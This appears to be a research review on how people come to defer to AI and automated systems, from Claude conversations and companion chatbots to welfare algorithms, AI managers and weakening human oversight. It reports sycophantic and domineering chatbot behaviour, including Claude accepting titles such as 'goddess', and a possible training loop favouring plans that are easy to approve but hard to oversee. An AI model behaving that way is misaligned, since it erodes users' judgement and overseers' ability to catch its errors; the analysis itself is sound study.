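Anthropic emphasises that users usually asked for what Claude gave them, such as a judgement on whether they were wrong or a reply to text back. In some groups of conversations, users requested romantic messages before nearly every exchange with the person they were pursuing, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgement, not as Claude overriding it.

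That description doesn't fit all the evidence in the paper. In one group of severe cases, Claude frequently presented itself as a divine guide and accepted titles such as "goddess" or "mother". Even if a user offered the role, Claude could have declined it, and the company that trains the model has a good deal of control over how it replies.

### Approval as a training signal

Sharma and colleagues applied their ratings to more than 500,000 Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had given a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over this period, particularly after May 2025. All four amplifying factors also became more common, with vulnerability increasing the most.

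The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took place over months. Personal topics also became more common, but this can't fully explain the increase because the rates rose within those topics too.

A change in who gives feedback, and why, could produce a similar trend. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 200 are complaints about code that doesn't work. If a better model ends those complaints, the risky share rises from 4% (40 of 1,000) to 5% (40 of 800), although the number of risky conversations stays the same. The data are consistent with a change of this kind, since the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later.

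Users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, presumably because they regretted it. It stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, since people who don't know a chatbot has misled them have no reason to complain.

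Timing may also explain part of this extra approval. The researchers compared risky conversations with the average approval rate for the whole period, 79.8%, but both risk and approval were higher towards the end. A type of conversation that occurred only in October 2025 would have scored nearly four points above that average even if users liked it no more than other conversations that month.

Approval matters because developers use human preferences to train chatbots. People compare replies, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will like. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get higher scores from that model. If people prefer a confident verdict on their husband to a question about what they want from the marriage, the chatbot will give more verdicts, even if nobody intends this. Developers now combine human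 preferences with other methods, including training data based on written principles, which may or may not counteract the effect.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether using a preference model to select replies changes how often they are disempowering. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting from a larger number of replies imitates stronger training. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting with it neither substantially increased nor reduced the share of disempowering replies.

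So the test suggests that ordinary training may do little to stop chatbots from being domineering, but it doesn't show that training makes them more so. The measure is also debatable. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the chatbot to "just decide" what to do next. The preference model gave a much higher score to a reply that ordered the user to go and eat than to one that gave similar advice but handed the decision back. The researchers' classification counts the first reply as disempowering, but many people would say a sensible friend would reply the same way.

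Cheng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sharma and colleagues, provide better evidence that agreeable replies can affect behaviour. They studied real conflicts between people and found that talking to a sycophantic model, one that flatters or agrees too readily, made users less willing to repair the relationship. The student who complains about her sister might ring her less often after using an app that takes her side, even as she comes to like the app more.

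### Companions over weeks and months

Studies that follow the same people over time mostly measure how much users need a chatbot, not whether they obey it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. The trial varied the mode of conversation (text or one of two voices) and the topic (personal, non-personal or anything the participant liked).

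The personal conversations tended to lower emotional dependence compared with open-ended ones, though they slightly increased loneliness. This suggests that intimacy is not the main cause of dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence, so a month of asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets may make someone as dependent on a chatbot as confiding in it would. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it, and heavier users were lonelier and more dependent. These last results are only correlations, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer.

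Researchers also asked participants at the start and end of the trial whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes the changes in the personal and open-ended groups as substantial, even though participants talked to ordinary ChatGPT for only five minutes a day. It treats these changes as evidence that getting support from an AI makes people more likely to seek support from AI again. This doesn't contradict the results on dependence, because a person can prefer to confide in a chatbot without feeling lost when it is unavailable.

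Other studies also have mixed results. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), one group of participants reported an 18% increase in dependence related to withdrawal, and another group reported an equally large increase in dependence related to failing to cut down. The researchers asked about many possible effects, so one or both increases could be due to chance. They also think their results support earlier findings that emotional use of chatbots may improve people's relationships.

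*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people accounted for the link. However, only 439 people answered the second survey. This could make companionship look worse than it is if mostly users who were doing well dropped out, or better if mostly the unhappiest did.

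Attachment may also change how people see themselves. *The User-In-Context Framework* summarises a survey by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which people who used companions more often were more attached to them. More attached users tended to have greater well-being but a less clear sense of self. Someone who is unsure who she is might more readily believe that a companion knows her better than she knows herself. But a survey at a single point in time can't show whether attachment made users less sure of who they were or whether they sought out companions because they were already unsure.

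A control group that doesn't use AI would help answer such questions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one, and assigned the other participants to chat with Replika for three weeks. But it measured social health and relationships, so it wasn't designed to show whether people would do what Replika told them.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to measuring authority. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary, neither this trial nor another by Kirk and colleagues found any lasting benefit to well-being from sustained use. People may keep following advice that does them no good because they can't see what would have happened otherwise. The student who drops her course on a companion's advice will never find out how she would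 have done in it, and if she is unhappy next term, she can turn to the companion again.

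## Machines as teachers, carers, managers and officials

Once a system has outcome control, people have a reason to go along with it whatever they think of it. A low mark from exam-marking software counts against a student even if she thinks the software is a poor judge of essays, and she can't delete it as she could a companion app she had lost faith in.

Compliance with a machine is harder to interpret at work than in the laboratory. Participants in laboratory studies of robot leaders usually had little to lose by refusing, so their obedience was some evidence of how they saw the robot. A shop worker who accepts a late shift from scheduling software might think the software has planned the rota well. She might think it has planned badly but that her employer is entitled to set her hours, or she might just need the money. Her employer's standing also gives the software some authority, since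 the shift appears on the official rota whether a person or the software chose it.

### Teachers and coaches

Most AI tutors explain things, set exercises and mark practice work, while a teacher still gives the grade. The systems that do affect grades tend to be less visible. In 2024 the Texas Education Agency used software to score most of the written answers in its state tests and sent about a quarter of them to human markers. A family that disputed a score could pay $50 to have a person re-mark the answer, and the state waived the fee if the score went up. Such software can direct pupils without giving them instructions, if they and their teachers start to favour whatever style of writing they think scores well.

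People object more readily when they have a human judgement to compare with the machine's. In 2020 England cancelled its school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. The model lowered about 39% of A-level grades. Students knew or could find out what their teachers had recommended, and after four days of protest the government abandoned the model's grades and used the teachers' instead. If the model's grades had been the only ones, students with disappointing results would have had no obvious reason to blame the model.

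An AI tutor can mislead pupils even if it has no control over their grades. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. One group used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which got the practice problems right only about half the time when the researchers tested it. These students still did 48% better in practice than students with no AI, but they did 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot, even though they didn't think they had learned any less.

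Many of them were probably copying answers to finish the exercise, so they relied on the chatbot without necessarily believing it had a right to direct them. A second version, which withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped to write, largely avoided the harm. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4, so pupils today have less reason to check answers and get less practice at checking them.

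Younger children may follow a machine even when they can see the right answer for themselves. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer and colleagues used a well-known conformity test in which people say which of several lines matches another in length. Children aged seven to nine got 87% of answers right when alone. When they sat with three small humanoid robots that sometimes all gave the same wrong answer, their score fell to 75%, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answers. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots.

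The robots in that experiment were more like classmates than teachers, so the children were responding to a group rather than a role. Their gullibility was limited, since they still got three quarters of the answers right. Preschool children can also take a machine's record of accuracy into account. In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann and colleagues (2023) found that five-year-olds preferred to learn new words from a robot that had named familiar objects correctly rather than from a person who had named them wrongly. Three-year-olds showed no clear preference. As with adults, a good record could lead the older children to accept a robot's mistakes.

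Robot coaches have less authority than teachers because adults can usually stop listening to them. Spitale and colleagues (2023) had robots lead well-being exercises for 26 employees of a technology company over four weeks. Participants responded better to a toy-like robot than to a childlike humanoid, perhaps because they expected less of it. The study didn't test whether participants would do something they disagreed with if a robot asked them to. An employee might find it harder to refuse if she thought the coach reported to her boss.

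A role can limit a machine's authority as well as create it. Earp and colleagues imagine a lonely user whose chatbot refuses to discuss his personal life and suggests that he look for help elsewhere. This reply seems sensible if the chatbot is a maths tutor, but badly wrong if its job is mental health screening. By the same reasoning, a pupil who accepts an AI tutor's corrections to her algebra might think the tutor had no authority to tell her to drop a friend. These limits are harder to see when software does several jobs under one name.

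### Carers

Arkansas used a system like the one in the invented example of the elderly woman who takes a tablet to protect her Tuesday visits. Nurses there used to assess disabled people at home and decide how many hours of care the state would fund. In 2016 the state had them ask each person a fixed set of questions instead, and an algorithm calculated the hours from the answers. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse could not explain or reverse the cut. Lawyers who challenged the system later found that it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly.

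The algorithm worked because the nurse and the state complied with it. Dobbs didn't have to believe it or follow its instructions. In many institutions, a system's power depends most on its authority over people like the nurse and state officials, who have less at stake in its mistakes than the patient does.

A program may in effect make a decision that is formally left to a human. In a 2023 lawsuit, families of patients accused the American insurer UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to end payment for care in nursing homes too early. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. But the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If that is right, case workers could not depart further from a prediction without missing their targets.

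The plaintiffs also claimed that the insurer reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. They treat the 90% as an error rate, which goes too far because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate matters more, because many wrong denials could go unchallenged. Many of these patients are old and ill, and appealing takes energy. Out of 1,000 denials, patients would appeal two, and the insurer would probably reverse both. If just a tenth of the other 998 denials were also wrong, about 100 people would have gone without care they were entitled to, and the insurer's records would show them as having accepted the decision.

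A system can gain a subtler kind of authority when it speaks for a patient. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) discusses advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they later became unable to decide. Relatives and clinicians then have to interpret those wishes, often in a crisis. The paper draws on a study in which people tried prototypes of AI agents that would represent them if they could no longer decide. Participants were wary of an agent that seemed to refine or reinterpret what they had said. They asked whether it would make the decision they would have made or the right one.

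Suppose a man records that he doesn't want a ventilator "if there's no hope". Two years later he is unconscious, and an AI system tells his daughter that he would accept a week on one, because he had often talked about wanting to see his grandson's wedding. She is still the one who signs the form, but to refuse, she would have to overrule what sounds like her father's own view. The system's authority comes from his apparent wishes, so it doesn't need to know more medicine than the doctors or hold any position at the hospital.

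The system could also leave the daughter better off. Sim and Choo think a carefully limited agent could relieve relatives of some of the burden by keeping a person's wishes stable and reducing doubt about what they were. Repeating the man's words to his daughter would do this. Telling her what he would have said about a situation he never considered is a different task, and she may not realise when the system switches to it.

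Sim and Choo describe a milder version of the problem in peer support, where people who have had mental health problems help others who have them. An AI system suggested replies to the supporters. Some found its suggestions a relief, but those that sounded too prescriptive or confident seemed to take responsibility away from the supporters. The paper is a short argument based on Sim and Choo's earlier studies, and it does not measure how often people followed the system's suggestions. People calmly trying out a prototype may also guard their own judgement more than a frightened relative would in the middle of the night.

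### Managers

In a warehouse, a worker's handheld scanner shows her which shelf to go to next. When she scans the item, the system records how long she took to follow the instruction and compares her rate over the shift with a target. According to documents that The Verge obtained in 2019, Amazon's system could also generate warnings and dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input. Amazon dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for this reason in roughly a year. The company said that supervisors could override the system.

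For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD asked more than 6,000 managers whether their firms used software to do at least some of the instructing, monitoring or evaluating of staff. The share that did was 90% in the United States, an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures include firms whose software only draws up a rota, so they don't show how many firms use AI in place of a manager.

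In most of these firms, human managers work with the software and can depart from what it recommends. But 28% of the managers worried that it was unclear who was accountable when a tool made a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't easily follow its logic. A worker who objects to a rating may therefore reach a manager who can change it but doesn't understand how the software arrived at it. The safest course for that manager is to leave the rating alone, because she would have to defend an override herself but can attribute an unfair rating to the system.

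*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants. People were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including when real money was at stake. The difference seemed to arise partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind.

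These results are reassuring up to a point. None of the participants could lose a job by refusing, and whether a supervisor seems to have a mind may matter less to a worker with rent to pay. The results also concern only the last person in the chain. Yasseri and colleagues cite research by Köbis and colleagues in which delegating to a machine made dishonesty easier, because machines carried out instructions that a human go-between might have refused. Suppose a sales director wants staff to mislead elderly customers. With a human team leader, both the leader and the staff have a chance to refuse. If software replaces the leader, the staff may be somewhat more likely to refuse, but there is no longer a human leader who could refuse before the instruction reaches them.

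How people see an AI manager also depends on whether they have just gained or lost by its decision. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025) reports this result from the bonus experiment described earlier, which had 556 American participants in teams of three. The manager was presented as a human or an AI, and as male, female or of no stated gender, but there was no manager and the choice was random.

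Winners afterwards rated their manager as more trustworthy, competent and fair, and losers generally rated theirs as less so. A winner may have reasoned that a manager who recognised her talent must be good at the job, but the award was no evidence of the manager's quality. Control over outcomes can therefore affect perceived authority as well as compliance, and a system that makes favourable decisions might gain an unearned reputation for competence.

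Losers were particularly harsh if they thought they had done more than their share. Cui and Yasseri measured this by taking each person's rating of her own contribution, out of 10, and subtracting the average rating she gave her two teammates. Someone who gave herself 8 and her teammates 5 and 7 would score:

8 − (5 + 7) / 2 = 2

Ratings of both human and AI managers fell among people who lost despite scoring high. So a worker's complaint about a machine's decision may have little to do with the fact that a machine made it.

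Both men and women who lost reacted more harshly to female AI managers, but the differences between managers were statistically significant only for men. Some of Cui and Yasseri's other comparisons are hard to use as evidence of gender bias because they compare people who lost under a female AI with people who won under a male human, which mixes the effect of the manager's gender with the disappointment of losing.

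*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two larger follow-up experiments, with 2,505 participants, that complicate the earlier findings. The experiments varied the AI manager's gender and how competent it seemed. Participants read a short description of the manager in one experiment and saw only a generated face in the other.

| Experiment | How participants learned the AI manager's gender | Effect on their ratings |
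|---|---|---|
| Cui and Yasseri | A label and a picture | Largest falls for female AI managers, among people who won nothing |
| Han and colleagues, text | "She", "he" or "the manager" in a description | None detected |
| Han and colleagues, faces | A masculine, feminine or neutral face | Feminine faces rated more competent and trustworthy, mainly by winners |

Gender seems to matter when people can see a face, but the direction of the effect is inconsistent, so these results don't support a general conclusion that people accept male AI managers more than female ones.

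The text experiment gives clearer evidence about competence. Winning or losing accounted for roughly 5% to 8% of the variation in ratings, and the description of the manager's competence for about 1% at most. Yet participants who lost rated a competent-sounding manager higher on all six measures, including fairness. The manager's choice was always random, so a few words about its abilities were enough to make an arbitrary decision seem fairer. The descriptions also mixed ability with manner, because the competent manager was confident and assertive, while the less competent one was cautious and gave in to opposition. Employers could use descriptions like these to make staff accept a bad system more easily, but both papers measured only ratings, so they don't show whether staff would obey it.

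### Officials

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. It had started that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. According to reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and keep the process free of corruption. That would have given it control over outcomes for every company that sells to the Albanian state.

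Rama has also described Diella's job much more modestly. In remarks that appear in Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, he denied that the government was letting Diella govern or take final decisions. He said its task was to process data and supply answers quickly. A company that loses a contract can challenge an official who rejected its bid after reading Diella's analysis, but it is much less clear whom the company could challenge if Diella made the award.

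A year after parliament approved the cabinet, Diella seems to have had little of either power. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that it has no building, staff or budget of its own, and that the government never named anyone legally responsible for its decisions. Reida Kashta, who runs Albania's procurement agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. Diella can therefore hardly have been awarding the country's contracts.

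The Constitutional Court took a similar view of Diella's legal status. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026) recounts that the opposition Democratic Party had argued that a virtual minister was unconstitutional and that the president had exceeded his powers by approving one. The court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026, with two judges dissenting, and published its reasons a month later. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of Diella as a program without legal capacity or rights of its own. The court regarded it as a tool for processing procurement data, not as a minister in the legal sense, so the rules on who may hold office didn't apply.

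Diella keeps its title, which confers no legal power but may still affect how people see the system. The actress Anila Bisha agreed to let the government use her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant, but not for a minister, and she is suing for €1 million. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes her complaint that people now call her Diella and believe she is a member of the government. Other Albanians were unimpressed from the start, and one predicted on social media that even Diella would be corrupt in Albania.

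Rama argued for Diella by saying that technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffee. That is true of the software, but people write the specifications, choose the data and run the servers. Prosecutors accuse officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built and operates Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and the agency's director has been under house arrest. ABC Color notes that there is no sign of anyone using Diella to rig tenders. If the agency's software did score bids, however, a dishonest official could influence the scores while losing bidders were told that an impartial machine had treated everyone equally.

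Diella probably has more influence in its old job, where citizens describe what they need in ordinary language and the system finds the service and helps prepare the document. A government publicity video featuring its avatar, in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, gives a figure of about 20,000 interactions a day. If that is roughly right, thousands of people a day depend on the assistant to tell them which form applies to them, and someone it sends to the wrong service might miss a benefit without knowing they qualified.

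Australia gave far more power to a system with no face or title. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt looked for people who had received too much in welfare payments. It compared the annual income in their tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks while on benefits. Where the figures didn't match and the person couldn't supply better evidence, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year. Take a woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average income was:

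(13 × 2,000) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

In fortnights when she earned nothing, the scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 and calculate that she had claimed too much. The method was an average, not sophisticated AI, and it made no sense for people with irregular work. It had power because the government then sent her a demand, and she had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

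When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered some A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or 88%, but that figure doesn't measure how many people complied, let alone how many agreed that they owed the money. Some probably paid because they assumed that the government's records were better than their own memory. Others paid because they couldn't find their payslips or were afraid of debt collectors.

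Some people had no chance to refuse, because the government could take the money out of their benefits or tax refunds. Deanna Amato found out about her supposed debt when the government took her tax refund. She sued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no legal basis.

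## What happens as deference spreads and checking declines

A wrong decision looks the same as a right one in the records until somebody challenges it. Deanna Amato did so with a lawsuit that helped to end Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. When people defer to a system and check less of its work, they notice fewer mistakes and may conclude that it has become more reliable. They then give it more to decide, so its authority can grow even if it never improves.

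### How fewer checks make a system look better

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a benefits office uses software to process 1,000 claims a month, and the software gets 5% of them wrong. Staff check half of the claims, and a check catches 80% of errors. The error rate that the office observes is:

observed error rate = true error rate × share of outputs checked × share of errors a check catches

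0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02, or 2%

A year later, staff check only 10% of the claims, and the observed error rate drops to 0.4%. The manager thinks the software has improved and gives it harder claims. The software gets 10% of these wrong, but by now staff check only 5%.

| Each month | First year | Second year | After the harder claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the software gets wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
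| Claims staff check | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| Errors staff find | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Errors staff miss | 30 | 46 | 96 |
| Observed error rate | 2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

By the end, the software makes twice as many mistakes as it did at the start, and the office finds a fifth as many.

The manager could avoid this mistake by dividing the errors found by the number of claims checked, which gives 4%, 4% and then 8%. But that works only if staff choose claims at random and remain as good at spotting errors. Checking less is reasonable if the software has improved, but she was wrong to treat a fall in reported errors as evidence of improvement, because the fall in checking fully explained it.

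### Do people check less over time?

Some of the best evidence comes from programmers who review the work of AI coding agents. On GitHub, a site where people share code, an agent can propose a change to a project, and a person then approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these proposals. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Just over half of the reviewers came to approve proposals more often, while 28% approved them less often. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review at the start to 0.79 at the end.

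The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. In January 2025, they approved agents' code less often than people's code for the same projects. By June, they approved the agents' code about 10 percentage points more often.

Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments reflects habit more than justified trust. That inference is shaky, because the agents received updates during 2025 and may have made fewer mistakes, which would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't say whether reviewers were missing more bugs.

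In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by controlling the errors. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its tests, and sometimes code with a defect that the tests didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem or misread the evidence when they saw it. Similarly, a check in the benefits office might catch nearly all of one kind of error and hardly any of another.

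People may also skip checks when a system has no track record. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people said they would accept an AI tool's summaries and reports without further checking after a short session with it.

Other studies found that experience made some people warier. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that 17% of students trusted GitHub Copilot less after first using it, and 37% did after extended use, though even then slightly more students reported a rise in trust than a fall. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 11 of 15 researchers had to keep re-establishing their trust by verifying what the tools produced. They were thinking aloud for the study, which may have made them more careful than usual.

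Experienced users may also check differently. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they are more likely to let this coding agent proceed without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. This may be a better use of their attention than approving every step, but it won't help much with the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted, which didn't look unusual.

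### Losing the skill to check

The share of errors that a check catches can fall too. If the benefits staff had become half as good at spotting mistakes, they would find errors in 2% of the claims they checked instead of 4%. Even a manager who divided the number of errors found by the number of checks would think the software had improved.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that when a machine does the routine work, its operator gets less practice but still has to take over when something unusual happens. She called this an irony of automation. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to people who supervise AI agents and argue that supervising erodes the abilities it requires.

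A study of colonoscopies provides some direct evidence that doctors can lose skill after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. That is a large drop for experienced doctors over a few months. But the study compared different patients before and after, and a heavier workload could also explain some of the drop.

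Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is weaker evidence of lost skill, since people who hand over part of a task can be expected to think less while doing it.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change.

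Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where she wants to go with GPS. The doctors' case is different because they need their skill to notice when the AI has missed something.

### What could break the loop

An obvious failure can make people start checking again. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had become careless, but said it "snapped me out of it" when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. However, people learn from such failures only to look for other obvious ones. If a developer fixes invented citations but not subtler mistakes, the failures that prompt users to check will decline faster than errors overall.

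Appeals can reveal errors that staff never looked for. But at the benefits office, someone the software overpaid has no reason to complain, so appeals will mostly reveal claims it wrongly refused. They will reveal few of those if appealing is difficult, as it was for the patients in the UnitedHealth case.

Competition could increase or reduce checking. If two rival systems give conflicting answers, at least one is wrong, so staff have a reason to check. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that competition between employers will reduce checking, because a company that keeps strict human oversight will be slower than one that doesn't.

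An office worker who doubts her chatbot may still use its figures if checking them takes too long, so distrust may limit deference less than one would expect. People can also trust AI more in one respect and less in another. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable while becoming less confident that it kept their data safe. Those people might share less with a system and still believe more of what it told them.

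### When the human looks worse

AI systems can also gain authority because people lose confidence in human decision-makers. A study led by the University of Exeter asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI systems and from human recruiters in public-sector hiring. The researchers randomized the order of the questions. The university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who considered AI first were more worried about human recruiters, while those who considered human recruiters first were less worried about AI.

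The comparison favoured AI whichever recruiter people were asked about first. If the first question had only made people think about discrimination, it should have increased concern about the second recruiter in both cases. People may judge a human more harshly when they can imagine a machine doing the job, and judge a machine more kindly when they are reminded of human flaws.

The study covered only hiring and measured the discrimination people expected. A person could think software less biased than a recruiter and still think it should not decide who gets a job. The result matters for the loop because the benefits office might respond to a bad error by comparing the software with its staff. If staff also make mistakes, and everyone now notices them, the office could keep using the software after a failure that would once have led it to stop.

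### One error and many users

Suppose two doctors each misread 5% of scans, and their errors are independent. The chance that both misread the same scan is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If two doctors each misread 5% of cases, and their errors are independent, a patient who consults both has a 0.25% chance of getting two wrong opinions. If both doctors defer to the same software, and it also misreads 5% of cases, the second opinion will repeat any error in the first. That raises the chance of two wrong opinions to 5%, twenty times as high, although neither doctor has become less accurate.

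Britain's Post Office provides a documented case of a repeated error, though its Horizon software was an accounting system, not AI. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branch accounts. The Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Many had called a helpline and been told that nobody else was having the problem, so each had to argue alone against a system that the Post Office and the courts presumed to be reliable. If they had known about one another, the number of complaints would have been evidence against Horizon.

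### Following harmful instructions

People can follow a machine in an emergency even after seeing it make a mistake. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a room one at a time. It made a navigation mistake on the way with half of them. When smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off, all 26 followed the robot, though they could have left by the door they came in through. The smoke was artificial, and some participants may have suspected that the researchers would keep them safe.

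*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months, with no researcher to step in, and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had recommended eating bromide or had mentioned it as a substitute for some other purpose, such as cleaning. The experiment was his own idea, and he needed only to believe that the two salts were interchangeable, so ChatGPT's epistemic authority may have mattered more than any instruction.

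### Overseers who approve too easily

A rule that a human must approve every decision offers little protection if the human approves them all. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that over two months, doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had picked out for rejection. The doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete and said the process sped up payment for routine tests.

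*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers well before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It treats approval without comprehension as meaningless. That goes slightly too far, because such approval can establish who is accountable, and a manager may reasonably rely on tests she couldn't have written. But it isn't evidence that anyone has found the work sound.

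Careless approval can also affect how a system behaves later, because developers use people's approval in training. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired overseers approve plans that are short and confident, training could favour those plans over ones that raise awkward questions, making the agents easier to approve but harder to oversee. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

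### Consent and social presence

Suppose the elderly woman's clinic tells her that its robot nurse is a machine, that it records what she says and that she can refuse its instructions. She agrees. The next morning she declines a tablet, and the robot pauses, lowers its head and asks again in a hurt voice. She knows it has no feelings, but refusing again seems rude, so she takes the tablet.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that informed consent may fail with social robots. Consent normally protects people by giving them the facts and letting them choose. But social robots prompt responses that people may be unable to stop even when they know the facts, much as a film can make people cry over a character they know is fictional. In one experiment the paper cites, a robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script that suited their cultural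 background. Another robot persuaded people to share intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own.

Robots can also mislead people about what they are agreeing to. A robot may close its eyes but keep recording through cameras elsewhere on its body. Or its designers may build it to hand something over but not take it back, which makes it awkward for a customer to change her mind.

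The argument is strongest for children and for people who depend on a robot's help. It is weaker as a claim about people in general, since more than half of the Manitoba participants eventually defied the humanoid robot. Human salespeople also use charm, and that doesn't make every sale invalid. Berzuk and colleagues answer that people have far less experience of robots, and that robots influence people without being influenced in return. A salesman may feel guilty about pressing a frail customer, but the robot nurse can repeat the same hurt voice all day.

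### Who takes the blame

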